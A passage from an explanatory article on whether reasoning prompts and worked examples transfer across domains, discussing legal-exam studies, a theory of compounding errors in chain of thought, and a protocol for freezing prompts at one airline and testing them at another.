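| Australian social security | 0.28 | 0.87 |
| Malaysian contracts | 0.38 | 0.41 |

All the Australian cases were about whether someone was a "dependent child" under the same few sections of one act. The Malaysian cases covered ten topics and each involved a different question, so the most similar case was often not very similar. Kang and colleagues conclude that examples help only if a similar case is available. Difficulty may explain some of the contrast, because the Malaysian analyses took about nine steps on average and the Australian ones about five. An example as close to the new case as the Australian ones were may also serve as a template to fill in. That is useful to an office that handles thousands of similar claims, but it isn't evidence that the model learned legal reasoning.

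A newer study shows that the benefit of a legal procedure depends on which rules come with it. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LEGO*, gave Qwen3-8B 723 civil-law questions from China's judicial exam, where an answer counts only if it includes exactly the right options:

| Articles of law in the prompt | Direct | Generic reasoning | IRAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.5% | 29.2% | 31.1% |
| Found by an ordinary search | 28.9% | 34.3% | 32.2% |
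| The correct ones | 31.1% | 34.7% | 37.9% |

IRAC beat generic reasoning by about 3 points when the model had the correct articles, but lost by 2 when it had those from the search, which missed most of the relevant law. Telling the model to apply "the rule" may do harm if it has been given the wrong rule. The gaps amount to only 15 to 23 questions, so they need confirmation. Results also depend on the score used, since without any articles, generic reasoning raised the share of fully correct answers but lowered F1, which gives partial credit, from 53.8 to 47.3.

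*EffiReason-Bench* tests transfer between more distant domains, with worked examples from one subject and questions from another. Ordinary step-by-step examples transferred best. Moving from competition mathematics to school mathematics changed accuracy less than moving from logic puzzles to common-sense questions. Methods that compress the reasoning did much worse. With one, each extra mathematics example made the model worse at common-sense questions, apparently because it copied the examples' terse style where it didn't fit.

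### When reasoning should survive a change of domain

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought*, offer a theory that accounts for several of these results. They treat a reasoning trace as a series of smaller questions, each of which can depend on the answers before it. To calculate 7 × 26, for instance, a model can ask itself:

1. 7 × 2 = 14
2. 10 × 14 = 140
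3. 7 × 6 = 42
4. 140 + 42 = 182

A model that was not trained on multiplying a one-digit number by a two-digit one can still get the answer by reasoning, which breaks the problem into smaller ones of kinds that were in its training data.

The theory splits the possible error into two parts:

> total error ≤ error on the last question if every earlier answer was right + error from having followed a wrong path

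The first part of the error is small if the last question resembles the training data, and reasoning can help here. The second part is the error that reasoning adds through mistakes in earlier steps. If the model gets 7 × 2 wrong, it will then answer the wrong questions, however well it answers them.

How fast the second part grows depends on two numbers. The first, φ, is how strongly the model's answer changes when the question changes slightly. The second, δ, is how strongly the next question changes when the earlier questions and answers do. In the simplest case, the bound on the error after *K* steps is proportional to

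> 1 + r + r² + … + r^(K−2), where r = φ × δ.

With six steps, the sum is about 1.9 if r = 0.5, 5 if r = 1, and 31 if r = 2. Early mistakes therefore fade in the first case, add up in the second and compound in the third. If φ is below 1 and δ is above 1, a more complicated formula applies, and errors can compound even though the model itself dampens them.

This suggests checking which steps become unfamiliar when a classifier moves to a new hospital or airline. If a second hospital writes its tumour reports in a different style, the percentages and thresholds are still the same once the model has extracted the measurements, so reasoning should still help. In the medical image tests, the unfamiliar step was the first one, describing the scan, and every later step relied on that description. The theory would then predict that reasoning hurts performance, and that performance recovers once someone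 supplies a good description, which is roughly what happened.

Thresholds are a second reason for caution. Zhang and colleagues prove that if any part of the process can jump suddenly, a nearly perfect model can still have an arbitrarily large error. Such jumps are common in classification. If a patient's smallest tumour total was 60 mm, a reading of 71.9 mm means stable disease and one of 72.1 mm means progression, because the threshold for progression is a 20% increase. Where many cases lie close to a threshold, small misreadings at a new site can change many labels.

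The theory is more useful for deciding what to check than for predicting a score, because it gives a worst case and nobody knows φ or δ for a real model reading real records. It also assumes that the rule for choosing the next question is already available. In the arithmetic test by Stechly and colleagues, the models answered every single step correctly but one still failed on long expressions, so the failure may lie in choosing the next question.

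### Choosing a prompt at one site and testing it at another

A more direct test of whether a gain transfers is to choose the prompts on one site's data, freeze them and compare them all on another site's data. None of the experiments above did this with two working sites, though it needs no new methods.

Suppose airline A develops a classifier for maintenance reports and airline B wants to use it. Airline A writes four prompts, one for each combination of including or omitting the maintenance rules and asking or not asking the model to reason. It should spend the same effort on each, for example by trying ten wordings of every prompt. Otherwise the prompt it worked on most will probably score highest. Airline A also sets aside some of its labelled reports and doesn't use them to choose between prompts.

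Then it freezes everything that could affect the result:

- the wording and any worked examples;
- the model version and its built-in reasoning setting;
- the number of samples and how the system combines them;
- the script that reads the label;
- the threshold, if there is one.

Engineers at airline B label a sample of their own reports without seeing the model's answers. The sample should have B's natural mix of safe and unsafe aircraft. If unsafe aircraft are too rare to measure recall, B can add more reports of them, provided it gives the false-alarm figures for the natural mix. All four prompts then run on the same reports, and an unreadable reply counts as a failure.

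Some invented accuracies show why all four prompts are necessary:

| Prompt | A, reports used for choosing | A, reports kept back | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 71 | 70 | 62 |
| Generic reasoning | 70 | 68 | 63 |
| Rules only | 82 | 80 | 66 |
| Rules and reasoning | 85 | 81 | 73 |

The best prompt's score fell from 85 to 81 at the same airline because the prompt was chosen on the reports where it scored 85. At B, it and the direct prompt both fell by 8 points, so B's reports are harder and the 11-point gain held. If B had tested only the best prompt, its score of 73 would have looked like a failure to transfer. Reasoning contributed more of the gain at B than at A. At A it added only one point to the rules, and a cost-conscious manager would have dropped it. At B it added seven, perhaps because B's mechanics describe worn brakes in words that the rules don't use.

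For a real decision, B would compare recall and the false positive rate instead of accuracy, and make a paired comparison on the unsafe aircraft alone. That comparison takes more data than most teams expect. Even if the same prompt is correct in every disagreement, McNemar's exact test needs at least six disagreements to give a p-value below 0.05. If the two prompts disagree on one unsafe aircraft in ten, B would need about 60 unsafe aircraft to get six disagreements.

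The test also assumes that the items are independent, but ten reports about the same aircraft are not. *IndustrialKnowEval* handles a similar problem by resampling whole source documents instead of single questions, and B could resample all the reports about an aircraft together. When comparing several prompts, B should also correct for the number of tests, as Chen and colleagues did in their study of exam questions.

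A frozen threshold needs a separate check because one that flags 1% of sound aircraft at A might flag 4% at B. B can reset the threshold using a separate set of reports about sound aircraft, then compare the prompts again at the same false positive rate. If the difference between two prompts disappears, it came from the threshold.

The team should test again whenever the model version changes, since the ranking of prompts can change with the model. It also needs a new test if it rewrites the prompt in response to B's results, because B's reports are then part of the development data. Testing on a fresh sample from B would show how well the new prompt works there, and testing on reports from a third airline would show whether it transfers.
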